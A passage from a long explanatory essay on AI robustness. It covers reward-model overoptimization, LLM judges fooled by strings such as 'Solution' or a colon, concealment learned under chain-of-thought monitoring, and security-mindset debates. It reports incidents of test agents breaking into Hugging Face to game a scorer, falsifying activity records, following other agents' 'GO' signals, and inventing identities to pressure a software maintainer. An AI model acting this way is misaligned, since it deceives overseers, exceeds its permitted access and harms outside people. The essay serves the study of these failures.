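The last two figures together give an 80% chance that transformative AI arrives while it is still exploitable. The essay presents all three as subjective estimates, not results from a model or survey. Its best argument for the middle case is that defenders won in cryptography after decades of broken ciphers. For the last case, it points out that intelligence hasn't made humans immune to manipulation, since some cult members have given up their possessions, freedom and even lives.

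If robustness is never solved, an attacker could trick even a well-meaning AI into acting against the people it serves. In the worst of the possible outcomes the essay describes, AI systems exploit each other constantly. The damage might be smaller than in a conventional war if they mostly take each other's wealth without destroying it.

Another possibility is deterrence, in which states or AI systems hold back because they fear retaliation. The essay argues that this would be unstable, because a victim often can't tell who was behind a computer attack and many more parties can launch one than can launch a nuclear missile. Attacks that pass between agents would make the attacker even harder to identify. The agent that Ash tried to shut down received an email from Ash, not from the researcher behind the attempt. A victim in that position could easily retaliate against the wrong party.

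AI systems might instead agree not to attack each other, and modify themselves so that they provably can't. The essay mentions that such a change would be hard for others to verify. A network that provably never attacks, whatever input it receives, would also need much of the robustness that this scenario assumes is out of reach, so the agreement would probably have to rely on controls outside the network, such as limits on what it can connect to.

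The last possibility is that one system, or a group of cooperating developers, gets so far ahead that it can defend itself against everyone else. The essay compares this with the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given the United Nations a monopoly on nuclear technology, and acknowledges the danger of concentrating so much power. FAR.AI's own work on Go casts doubt on this possibility, because it suggests a large lead in general ability may not protect a system from a weaker opponent that has searched for its flaws.

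Evidence since 2023 is mixed. The best protections against jailbreaks have become much harder to break, which supports the case for steady progress, but *Claudini* and the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges show that AI has also made attacks easier, as predicted in the essay. Hagendorff and colleagues fear a feedback loop in which better models keep weakening the safeguards of others. *Claudini* does not settle whether automation will favour attackers or defenders.

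The essay proposed a more direct test, which is to measure whether robustness to attack improves as quickly as capability. The institute's comparison of models' capability and robustness is a rough version of this test, and it suggests that robustness will lag unless developers work on it deliberately.

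## Training as a search for flaws in the judge

The attacks described so far all involved a person or an agent pursuing a goal, but ordinary training can find and exploit a glitch without an attacker. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning. The model answers many questions, an overseer scores each answer, and the developers adjust the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The overseer is usually a reward model or a language model acting as a judge. The adjustment depends only on the score, whether or not the answer deserved it.

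A model can start exploiting a flaw in its judge suddenly as training gets stronger. In an idealised version of this training, an answer's probability grows in proportion to e^(βs), where s is its score and β is the strength of the training. Suppose a judge gives a meaningless string 10 points more than every other answer, and the untrained model writes that string once in a million answers. The trained model writes it about 2% of the time at β = 1 and about 55% at β = 1.4.

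Real training can only reinforce answers that the model produces, so it would never find a string that the model writes once in 10^20 answers. It might still reach that string in stages if similar strings also score a little too well, much as a thief can open a combination lock one dial at a time if each dial clicks at the right number.

### Selection makes rare errors common

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, makes the general argument in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018). In his first example, a random number from a standard bell curve exceeds 4 about 0.003% of the time, but the largest of 100,000 such numbers exceeds 4 about 96% of the time.

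In Garrabrant's second example, someone draws numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and picks the one farthest from 0.499. With ten numbers, the pick is about as likely to be near 0 as near 1. With 10,000, it is almost certainly near 1, because 1 is slightly farther from 0.499 than 0 is. If the reference point is 0.501 instead, the pick is almost certainly near 0. A tiny error in the reference point therefore hardly matters under weak selection but reverses the result under strong selection. Garrabrant stresses that this applies to any optimization, adversarial or not.

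The post opens with a puzzle about the number 82,000, which consists entirely of 0s and 1s when written in base 2, 3, 4 or 5. Nobody has proved that it is impossible for a number above 1 to have this property in bases 2 through 6. One reader thought the puzzle made the opposite point, because if no such number exists, even a superintelligence can't find one. That objection is correct, and the security argument needs its first premise because selection can only amplify flaws that exist.

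Suppose a judge scores answers accurately, except that it gives top marks to one worthless answer in 10,000. If a developer tests it on 1,000 random answers, there is a 90% chance of missing the flaw. If the developer then generates ten answers to each question and keeps the best-scoring one, that answer will be worthless 0.1% of the time. With 10,000 answers per question, this rises to 63%, and with 100,000 it is practically certain.

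Economists call the wider problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The basketball example in the table comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019).

| Variant | Why the measure stops working | Example |
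|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the measure also selects for noise | A team picks basketball players by height alone |
| Extremal | The highest scores lie where the usual relationship no longer holds | A judge learns that longer answers are better, and the model's answers become far too long |
| Causal | Somebody changes the measure without changing what it stood for | A teacher raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything |
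| Adversarial | An agent with different goals takes advantage of the measure | People breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones |

The extremal variant needs no second agent, because the search for high scores can move into a region where the judge has little experience and makes mistakes. The adversarial variant requires an agent with its own goals, which can take the overseer's methods into account when it decides how to behave. A training process is an adversary in the broad sense, because it searches, but the failures it causes are mostly extremal in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. In the cobra story, which may be a legend, the reward gave people the goal of producing dead cobras, and training might likewise give a model the goal of getting high scores.

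The harm from strong selection depends on the judge's largest errors. If the score is the true quality plus independent bell-curve noise with the same spread, half of any gain in the score is real. More selection then improves the answers by less than the score suggests, but it never makes them worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law weak when further optimization is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful, and long tails make harm more likely. A glitch that earns a worthless answer top marks is a rare and very large error, so glitches are the kind of flaw that should make over-optimization harmful.

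### Where the true reward peaks

Measuring this effect directly would take a huge number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, to imitate its choices between pairs of answers, and then optimized a language model from the GPT-3 series against these smaller models.

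They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one. The other method was reinforcement learning. For both, they measured how far the model's answers had moved from where they started with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Its unit here is the nat. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward R followed these formulas:

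- Best-of-n selection: R = d(a − bd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Roughly, a describes how quickly the true reward rises at first, and b describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = a/2b, where it equals a²/4b, and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

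With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25, and a measured score that rises in a straight line as 1.2d, best-of-n selection gives these results:

| Answers per question | Distance d | Measured score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 4.8 | 0 |

A developer who sees only the measured score would conclude that choosing from 22,000 answers is much better than choosing from 147, although the true reward has already fallen by a quarter. The straight line simplifies the measured scores, which kept rising but were harder to model than the true reward. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per question and then confirmed it with up to 60,000, so the last row of the table is an extrapolation.

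Larger reward models had a lower b, which means they were harder to exploit. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. In a comparison of only two language model sizes, the larger model gained less from optimization but didn't exploit the reward model any more than the smaller one.

The smooth curves are averages over many questions. One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, the reward model picked "A sponge", but from 100 it picked a description of a tornado, which had a much lower true reward. From 30,000 it picked an answer about potholes. The large model, which was supposed to represent the truth, scored the pothole answer slightly above the sponge, so it was evidently a flawed judge too.

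Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to extremal failures, because regressional failures can't cause it under their assumptions about noise. They did not expect their models to be capable of adversarial strategies, and they warn that the formulas may not hold for models that are.

These experiments are four years old, and their formulas are best read as a first description. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a model on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. Correcting for the length of answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

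*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a ceiling on the true gain that grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the ceiling by only about 41%. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-weight model as the source of truth, the square root of log M explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in the best gain. A plain logarithm fit slightly better in two of the tests, so the exact form is uncertain. The tests used a fixed pool of answers and did not involve training a model against the judge or using human preferences.

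The theory assumes that the quality of answers follows a bell curve. It describes the limits of a judge that knows too little, but doesn't cover a judge with a glitch that makes it give top marks to nonsense.

### Judges that accept a colon

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case of a glitch that emerged while training a model to answer questions with known answers. Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with the correct answer and replied yes or no, and a yes earned a reward. In one run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence rose sharply. The model had stopped answering the questions and was writing only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept accepting as correct.

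The team then tested ten such strings on other judges, using five sets of questions that ranged from school arithmetic to mathematical olympiad problems. The strings included a blank space, a full stop, a colon and the word for "solution" in other languages. None of them contains an answer, so a judge made an error whenever it marked one as correct.

| Judge | Average share accepted | Highest share for any string and collection |
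|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM, an existing model trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM 7B, the team's repaired judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

As a judge, Claude 4 Sonnet marked a blank space as the right answer to olympiad problems 56% of the time, a mistake no human teacher would make. A model in training can also get more reward by exploiting such a flaw than by solving the problems. Qwen2.5-72B, also acting as a judge, accepted the word "Solution" as the answer to 91% of the olympiad problems, probably far more than a small model could solve.

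The judges may make errors because they solve the question themselves instead of evaluating the response. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on such judges, describes a flaw with this root cause and reports that larger models do this more. One of Zhao and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. When they removed the question from the judge's prompt and left only the response and the correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B's error rate on school arithmetic fell from 88% to zero. On general reasoning questions it fell only from 62% to 50%, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

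A bigger judge isn't reliably safer. Among Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 to 14 billion weights combined few errors with good judgment, while those with 32 and 72 billion were easier to fool. The smallest model accepted the fewest empty responses but hardly agreed with human graders. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five verdicts also had mixed results, lowering the 72-billion-weight model's average error rate from 67% to 51% but raising the 7-billion-weight model's from 13% to 40%.

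Zhao and colleagues repaired the judge by taking 20,000 solutions written by another model, keeping only the first sentence of each, labelling them as wrong, and adding them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. None of the ten test strings appeared among the additions. The repaired judge was about as accurate as before on real responses, and its agreement with human graders was 0.90, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM. Most of its resistance came from the ordinary examples, however. Training the same base model on those examples alone, which produced Multi-sub RM, reduced the average error rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the 20,000 shortened solutions removed most of the remaining errors.

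The team tested the repair on ten fixed strings of a kind it already knew about. The same sort of test misled the designers of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. A new training run would search for different strings, and the team showed that more exist by automatically finding phrases with similar embeddings. GPT-4o accepted one of these, "mental process", as the answer to 16% of the arithmetic questions. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* also describes judges that miss harmful content when a stray character or emoji splits a word into unusual tokens, a problem similar to the glitch tokens found in 2023.

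### Which kinds of training put the overseer at risk

FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* compares several plans for training safe AI. Each plan has a main system that will act in the world and a helper that trains or checks it. The essay rates the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper.

| Plan | How it works | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
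|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | The helper scores answers | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | AI helpers assist people in judging work too hard for them to judge alone, for example through debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | The model copies examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | Copies of an imitator answer parts of a question, and a new model learns from the combined answers | High | Low | Medium |
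| Auditing tools | The helper inspects the finished model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The ratings are the essay's subjective judgments. The main system's ability to exploit the helper depends on its computing power and how much it knows about the helper, which can range from a vague idea of its methods to full access to its weights. In reinforcement learning, the main system has an incentive to exploit the helper because doing so is one way to get the high score it is trained to achieve. The word "incentive" does not imply that the system wants anything.

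Imitation learning carries less of this risk because training only pushes the model to match its examples. It doesn't reward an odd string that would fool a judge if that string never occurs in the examples. The nearest equivalent of exploiting the overseer is memorising the examples too closely, which the essay describes as fairly harmless. But imitation stops improving at roughly human performance, so a developer who wants more has a reason to accept riskier methods. It also doesn't protect against flaws in the examples themselves, as in the innocuous-looking datasets that Ye and colleagues generated.

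The amplification plan aims to exceed human performance without a score that could be exploited. Its main system is made of copies of the helper, so it is very capable of exploiting the helper's weaknesses, but it has a reason to avoid questions that would make a copy fail. If a copy does fail, its bad answer can spread through the rest of the work.

An audit gives the model no training signal, but it can still create some selection pressure. If developers abandon every training run that fails the audit and start again with different settings, they select for models that pass, including any that pass because the audit has a flaw. Machine learning researchers have a similar problem when they try so many designs on the same test set that the best score partly reflects luck.

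### Limiting the damage

Developers commonly respond by limiting how far training may move the model from its starting point, often with a penalty on the KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the penalty worked about as well as stopping training early, so it prevented some damage but didn't yield a better model at any given distance from the starting point. They caution that this result may depend on their settings. Aouad and colleagues suggest that the limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a thousand times as much data might justify only doubling the limit.

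A limit on divergence from the untrained model protects poorly against a glitch, because training can make the model favour a single string without moving far from it overall. If the untrained model would give a certain answer to a question once in a million times, a limit of 1 nat allows training to raise that to nearly one in ten, and a limit of 10 nats to about three in four. Gao and colleagues note more generally that a very small but well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially.

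A second response is to retrain the overseer as the model changes, so that its training covers the strange answers the model has begun to produce. Gao and colleagues used their formula to calculate the effect of covering the same distance in k rounds, with a new reward model for each. The true reward would be higher by b × d × log k than with a single reward model. At the distance where a single reward model would have reached its peak, ten rounds would give 3.3 times the true reward. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it assumes that a and b stay the same in every round. It can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

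Retraining has the same weakness as the nine rounds of defence for KataGo, which stopped each known attack but left others. It works best when the developer finds the exploit quickly, as Zhao and colleagues did because the responses became absurdly short. Using several reward models together can also reduce exploitation but does not eliminate it, according to work that Aouad and colleagues cite. Reward models trained on similar data may well give high scores to the same nonsense.

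People can also correct the overseer's mistakes, but the FAR.AI essay objects that the model may exploit the overseer faster than people can supply corrections, or may learn to fool the people too. Gao and colleagues mention an early example of fooling people, in which a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. Scalable oversight should make people harder to fool, but according to the essay it can't protect against behaviour that fools both the people and their AI helpers.

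Another precaution is to keep a second overseer out of the training and use it only to measure the result, as Gao and colleagues did with their large model. This would have revealed the peak in the table above. The second overseer becomes less useful each time developers use it to choose between models, because they then begin to select models that exploit its flaws as well.

### From useless answers to concealment

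The mildest outcome is a useless model, and there is solid evidence that it happens. The model that wrote "Solution" would have wasted a training run, but it endangered no one, and its developers could hardly have missed the failure.

Work that scores well but is subtly wrong is a more serious problem. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a model being trained on programming tasks had learned to pass tests without solving the problems, for example by making the program quit before the tests ran. A customer who received such code might not notice until it failed. The flaw was in an ordinary testing program rather than a neural network, but training exploited it in the same way.

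The same research produced some of the most direct evidence of learned concealment. A second model read the first model's written reasoning and was good at spotting plans to cheat. When the researchers made its verdict part of the reward, the model in training kept cheating but eventually stopped writing down its intention to do so. This could happen without any plan to deceive, because the reward penalised cheating that the monitor detected and training therefore favoured cheating that it missed. For a developer, the result is nearly as bad as deliberate deception, because the monitor reports no problem.

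Exploiting an overseer may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also misbehaved in unrelated tests, and sometimes sabotaged code meant for safety research. The researchers had given the model information about ways to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen without that information. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, which suggests that its spread depends on what the model learns about itself as well as on the exploit.

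The evidence for catastrophic harm is still theoretical. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Marklund and colleagues in which an agent that optimizes a flawed objective over a very large set of possible outcomes causes a catastrophe with high probability. It is an open question how closely real training resembles that model. The experiments of 2025 support the steps of the argument up to concealment, but the researchers had another way to see what the model was doing, which a developer with only the overseer's score would not have.

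## A misaligned model as the adversary

Training finds a judge's flaws by reinforcing whatever happens to score well, but a misaligned model could look for them on purpose. It could try to work out what its overseer checks and behave well only in those cases. For this adversary, the fourth premise depends on how likely developers are to build such a model, and the fifth depends on what the model could do before they noticed.

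### Building an AI that is not an opponent

Yudkowsky has long argued that AI designers need something close to a security mindset, but he doesn't think AI design and security are the same. Burglars exist whatever a bank does, while developers make the AI themselves, and if all goes well it never becomes their opponent. He calls this a large "if" and thinks designers need similar scrutiny to achieve it, because a strong optimizer finds whatever scores highest under the goal it actually has, and that may be something its designers never pictured.

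His main example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. No real computer could run AIXI, but its behaviour follows from its definition as an agent that maximizes a reward signal. Hutter imagined that its makers would control the signal and use it to teach AIXI what they wanted. Nick Hay, one of his students, pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of the signal. AIXI would then be doing what its definition requires, not malfunctioning.

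Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, thought that an AI with the goal of compressing sensory data better would do science and make art. Both do help with compression, but the AI could score far higher by building a device that encrypts a long string of zeros and then reveals the key, because data that had looked random would then compress to almost nothing. Yudkowsky suspects that people overlook such strategies because they stop searching once they find one they like.

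He also argues that a strange case in which an AI design fails matters because it shows that the design is wrong, and stronger optimization may expose the same error in a way nobody foresaw. This differs from the concern in computer security, where a small flaw is worrying because an attacker may combine it with others. He compares his view with NASA's approach to software. If engineers learned that a space probe's operating system would crash when seven planets lined up, they would fix it, even though the planets will not line up during the mission and nobody is attacking the probe.

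The comparison is weaker for today's networks. A probe's programmers can find and correct the faulty code, but a language model behaves oddly in thousands of cases, and its developers can't tell which of them, if any, point to a mistake that matters. Miscounting the letters in a rare token, for example, is hardly evidence about a model's goals.

Yudkowsky's "non-adversarial principle" states that developers should design an advanced AI so that it and its operators never come into conflict. If the AI is looking for ways round its safeguards, the developers have already built it wrongly, even if it never finds one. *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* (Yudkowsky, 2017) applies the principle to an off switch. Designers should start by asking how to build an agent that doesn't mind if somebody presses the switch, and ideally wants the switch to be there.

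Nobody knows how to do this reliably, because searching for a way to achieve one goal involves searching for ways to achieve others. A sufficiently capable AI that looks for the best way to fetch coffee will notice that it can't fetch any if someone switches it off. Its designers would have to remove that line of reasoning while keeping the useful ones, which Yudkowsky calls a major open problem.

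He would still keep an AI under development off the internet, but only as a fallback, because he doubts that any barrier would hold against an opponent much more intelligent than people. A nuclear power station similarly has a concrete shell in case the core melts, although nobody plans to let it melt.

One of his stories illustrates why. A builder stores a 20-character password in a machine, proves mathematically that the machine can answer a guess only with yes or no, and surrounds it with a fortress. The proof is correct but doesn't cover timing, and a cryptographer gets the password by measuring how long each "no" takes. The machine compares the guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess that begins correctly takes slightly longer to fail. With 95 possible characters, the cryptographer needs at most 1,900 different guesses instead of up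 to 4 × 10^39, though each must be repeated many times to average out random delays.

Even so, an attacker's intelligence helps only if the system has a flaw to find. In the dialogue MIRI published in 2017, Coral says that an opponent's higher IQ makes no difference against a system with no way of misbehaving, which is what the builder in the story thought he had.

It makes sense to treat robustness as a second line of defence for the sandbox or filter around a finished model. But the judges that developers use in training help determine what the model ends up aiming for. If those judges have glitches, training can produce the conflict that the non-adversarial principle is meant to avoid, so their robustness belongs to the first line of defence. Robustness also matters because human attackers will try to trick a model however good its goals are.

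### Pope's objections

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5%, argued in a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky that most fields get by without a security mindset, which is why people find it so counterintuitive. He asked readers to imagine a guide for parents on provably ensuring that their children have exactly the intended goals. He argued that following such a guide would be a terrible way to raise a child, and that human upbringing is the only known case of a powerful general intelligence acquiring values.

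The number of fields that use a way of thinking is weak evidence of whether AI needs it. The comparison with children is better because it concerns learning. But parents do face a mild form of the problem, such as when a child who gets sweets for tidying pushes everything under the bed. Parents can cope because they were once children themselves and are more capable than a small child. Developers may have neither advantage with a future AI.

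Pope also thinks machine learning is too strange for intuitions from other fields to help much, just as everyday intuitions about balls and waves mislead people about quantum mechanics. One oddity is that networks tolerate a lot of careless treatment. *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* gives the examples of doubling a model's size and swapping one model for another, and contrasts both with doubling a rocket's fuel in flight.

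One reply in that debate was that Yudkowsky's rocket stood for aiming an AI, while the careless changes concern its ability. If engineers randomly doubled the thrust in a navigation manoeuvre, the rocket might stay in one piece and still miss the moon. The fine-tuning experiments support this reply, because training on insecure code left models able to hold a conversation but changed how they behaved on subjects unrelated to code.

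Pope's most important objection is that training contains no adversary. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks may soon block almost none, because attackers switch to the 1% that work. A training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time would not lose its effectiveness this way, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, doesn't search for ways around the method. Pope therefore considers such a method very close to a full solution.

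He is right about gradient descent, but 99% may not be enough. If 50 separately trained models each had a 1% chance of being dangerously misaligned, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. Training can also do considerable damage without any planning, as happened when it led a model to exploit a judge that accepted the word "Solution" as an answer.

Pope accepts that the real task is building an AI that doesn't exploit the letter of its instructions. He thought researchers had already made enormous progress on it, mostly because large models learn in their initial training how to generalise sensibly from limited instructions. He also denies that training a model to do something usually makes the model want it. A language model predicts text well, but when a prompt offers it influence over its future training data, it doesn't simply pick the texts that are easiest to predict. He compares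 this to water, which runs downhill but never digs a deeper lakebed to get lower.

This view had some experimental support. *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* describes two attempts to produce an "optimization daemon", a part of a trained system that pursues its own goal. One appeared in an extremely simple toy system, but in a more realistic system the effect disappeared or was fading.

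Pope treats users who attack a model as a separate matter. People jailbreak ChatGPT, but it doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards jailbreaks. Even a good person would do bad things under enough pain or starvation, so the existence of inputs that corrupt a system doesn't make it misaligned. He thinks alignment depends on whether the system seeks or avoids such inputs, and that a model that avoids them is far easier to create than one immune to them all. The agents Doug and Mira did something like this when they agreed on a more cautious policy. But a model needs some warning to avoid an input, and the email in EchoLeak looked like ordinary correspondence.

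Pope also objects to the idea that the people who break AI systems are the ones who understand them. Everybody can see when someone has broken a cipher, but researchers disagree about what it means when someone gets a chatbot to misbehave. Some take it as proof that current training methods can't work, while Pope doesn't. Similarly, a glitch is easy to demonstrate, but whether it reveals anything about a model's goals is a matter of interpretation.

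### Whether the system is "thinking back"

One reader answered Pope that the core difference between software engineering and computer security is whether the system is "thinking back". The reader was frustrated that Pope looked for intelligence only in malicious users, when the point of artificial intelligence is that the system itself is intelligent. Pope replied that the laws governing training are not thinking back, but that if developers did create a misaligned AI, it would be, and a security mindset would then be appropriate. The reader agreed with both statements.

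The reader and Pope still disagreed about how likely developers were to produce an aligned AI. Developers choose the training data and the loss function, the formula that measures how wrong a model's outputs are. The reader believed that most choices would produce a misaligned AI, so developers need a security mindset while they are choosing, before any opponent exists. Pope thought alignment was much easier to achieve. Nobody could settle this by experiment in 2023, because the dispute was mainly about models more capable than any that existed.

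Another defender of the security mindset proposed calling a situation adversarial if the developers would be better off with a less capable AI, a test that doesn't require guessing at the model's motives. The reasoning is that safeguards depend on assumptions that are either true or false, and learning systems find out what is true. Suppose developers delete every document about a dangerous technique from the training data. A weak model learns nothing about the technique, but a strong one may infer it from what is missing, in which case the developers would prefer the weak one.

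This test is good at finding safeguards that rely on a model's ignorance. It proves less than intended, because a capable model that discovers a false assumption doesn't have to act on it. The model could report the gap, or do nothing until a user asks for the missing technique, in which case the user is the adversary. Whether discovery leads to harm depends on the model's goals, so the risk still depends on how likely misalignment is.

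### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a specified flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

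Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined the records at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had set up an unapproved message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it within a week. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

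According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their work would be scored, so that they could fool the scorer. They already had the answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the program. But they had also read the published paper about ExploitGym, which led them to believe that another model would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way.

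The agents were wrong about the scorer, which in OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents continued the attack for days without improving their score.

Many of the tasks seem to have been impossible. The test's creators estimate that about 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken through the specified flaw, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. About 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Yudkowsky once complained that designers picture an adversary who looks at a barrier and gives up. These agents rarely gave up, and those that spent longer reasoning sometimes tried riskier things.

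Many agents understood that the attack was outside their task. One noted that it should not harm real systems, paused, and carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others called the attack unethical and refused to join. Some agents worked on ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false entries. These entries were small, obvious trials intended for the automated scorer, not human readers, though the investigators can't rule out that they missed subtler ones.

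OpenAI ran this test without many of the protections it gives its customers. In later tests, its normal product settings reduced the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It was also not running its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent use a message board, but the managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant that was.

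### The runs with live internet access

Two weeks later, on 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test and contained the problem within about an hour. The institute had run a single challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unapproved action on the live internet against real people or organisations, and the institute counted 19 such actions.

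Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the tests covered seven models and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, the institute describes agents that tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed. It still called the Mythos case the clearest example it had seen of an AI using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

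The institute named five factors that may have contributed. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute had switched off some of the models' safeguards and had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. The models sold to customers do not come in this configuration.

Ten runs in 122 is a rate of about 8%, which is high for behaviour this serious. But at that rate, the institute would have had about a 43% chance of seeing nothing wrong if it had run the challenge only ten times.

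### What the agents attacked, and whether they were misaligned

Glitches in neural networks played a small part in both incidents.

| Target | Incident | Weakness that the agents used or looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Servers at OpenAI and Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Flaws in ordinary software, and leaked credentials |
| The scorer | Hugging Face | False records, meant for a model that was not there |
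| Other agents | Hugging Face | Readiness to treat another agent's message as permission |
| The maintainer of an open-source project | UK institute | Human trust |

The agents' readiness to obey each other comes closest to a glitch. It resembles prompt injection, and OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. The agents also falsified records to deceive an overseer that they believed was a neural network. They tried to change the evidence it would see, and apparently did not look for nonsense inputs that would make it give a wrong verdict. As Schneier would expect, the attackers mostly bypassed the neural network.

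OpenAI accurately describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", but it is harder to say whether the models themselves were misaligned. Most of the agents were trying to get a passing mark, which is close to what OpenAI had asked for, but they used methods it would have forbidden. A reader of Cotra's essay on the incident doubted that "rogue agency" was the best description, because a system trying very hard to complete a task may find it useful to hide information or influence its evaluator.

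This explanation doesn't cover the agents that stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and information for the group, or those that knowingly risked failing their tasks to run experiments for it. Nobody had given them the aim of helping the group, but it may have come from training, since OpenAI trains agents to cooperate in some settings. Wijk and colleagues did not study whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, so their report isn't evidence of a lasting hostile goal.

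Calling the model "misaligned" is more debatable in the UK institute's runs because they lacked explicit prohibitions. But a human security tester would not need a rule against inventing people to pressure a stranger, and an agent that does need one lacks something its developers wanted it to have.

The incidents weaken Pope's claim that training usually involves no clever opponent. No user tricked the agents into attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that attempts to look for hidden files and probe the system's limits became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced them. This is how exploits found by chance during training can lead to a model that looks for them deliberately.

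Other evidence favours Pope. Ordinary product settings made a very large difference, and some agents refused, unprompted, to take part. The tests also told the models to attack something and gave many of them unsolvable tasks. The fourth premise now has real support for models under test, but much less for a model doing ordinary work with its usual safeguards.

### When a flawed overseer approves a dangerous model

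Neither incident came near a catastrophe. The agents took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI's customers lost nothing. Glitches could contribute to a disaster mainly through a model that oversees other models. A company might use one model to decide whether another is safe, fail to notice a flaw in the overseer's judgment, and give the approved model control over something dangerous.

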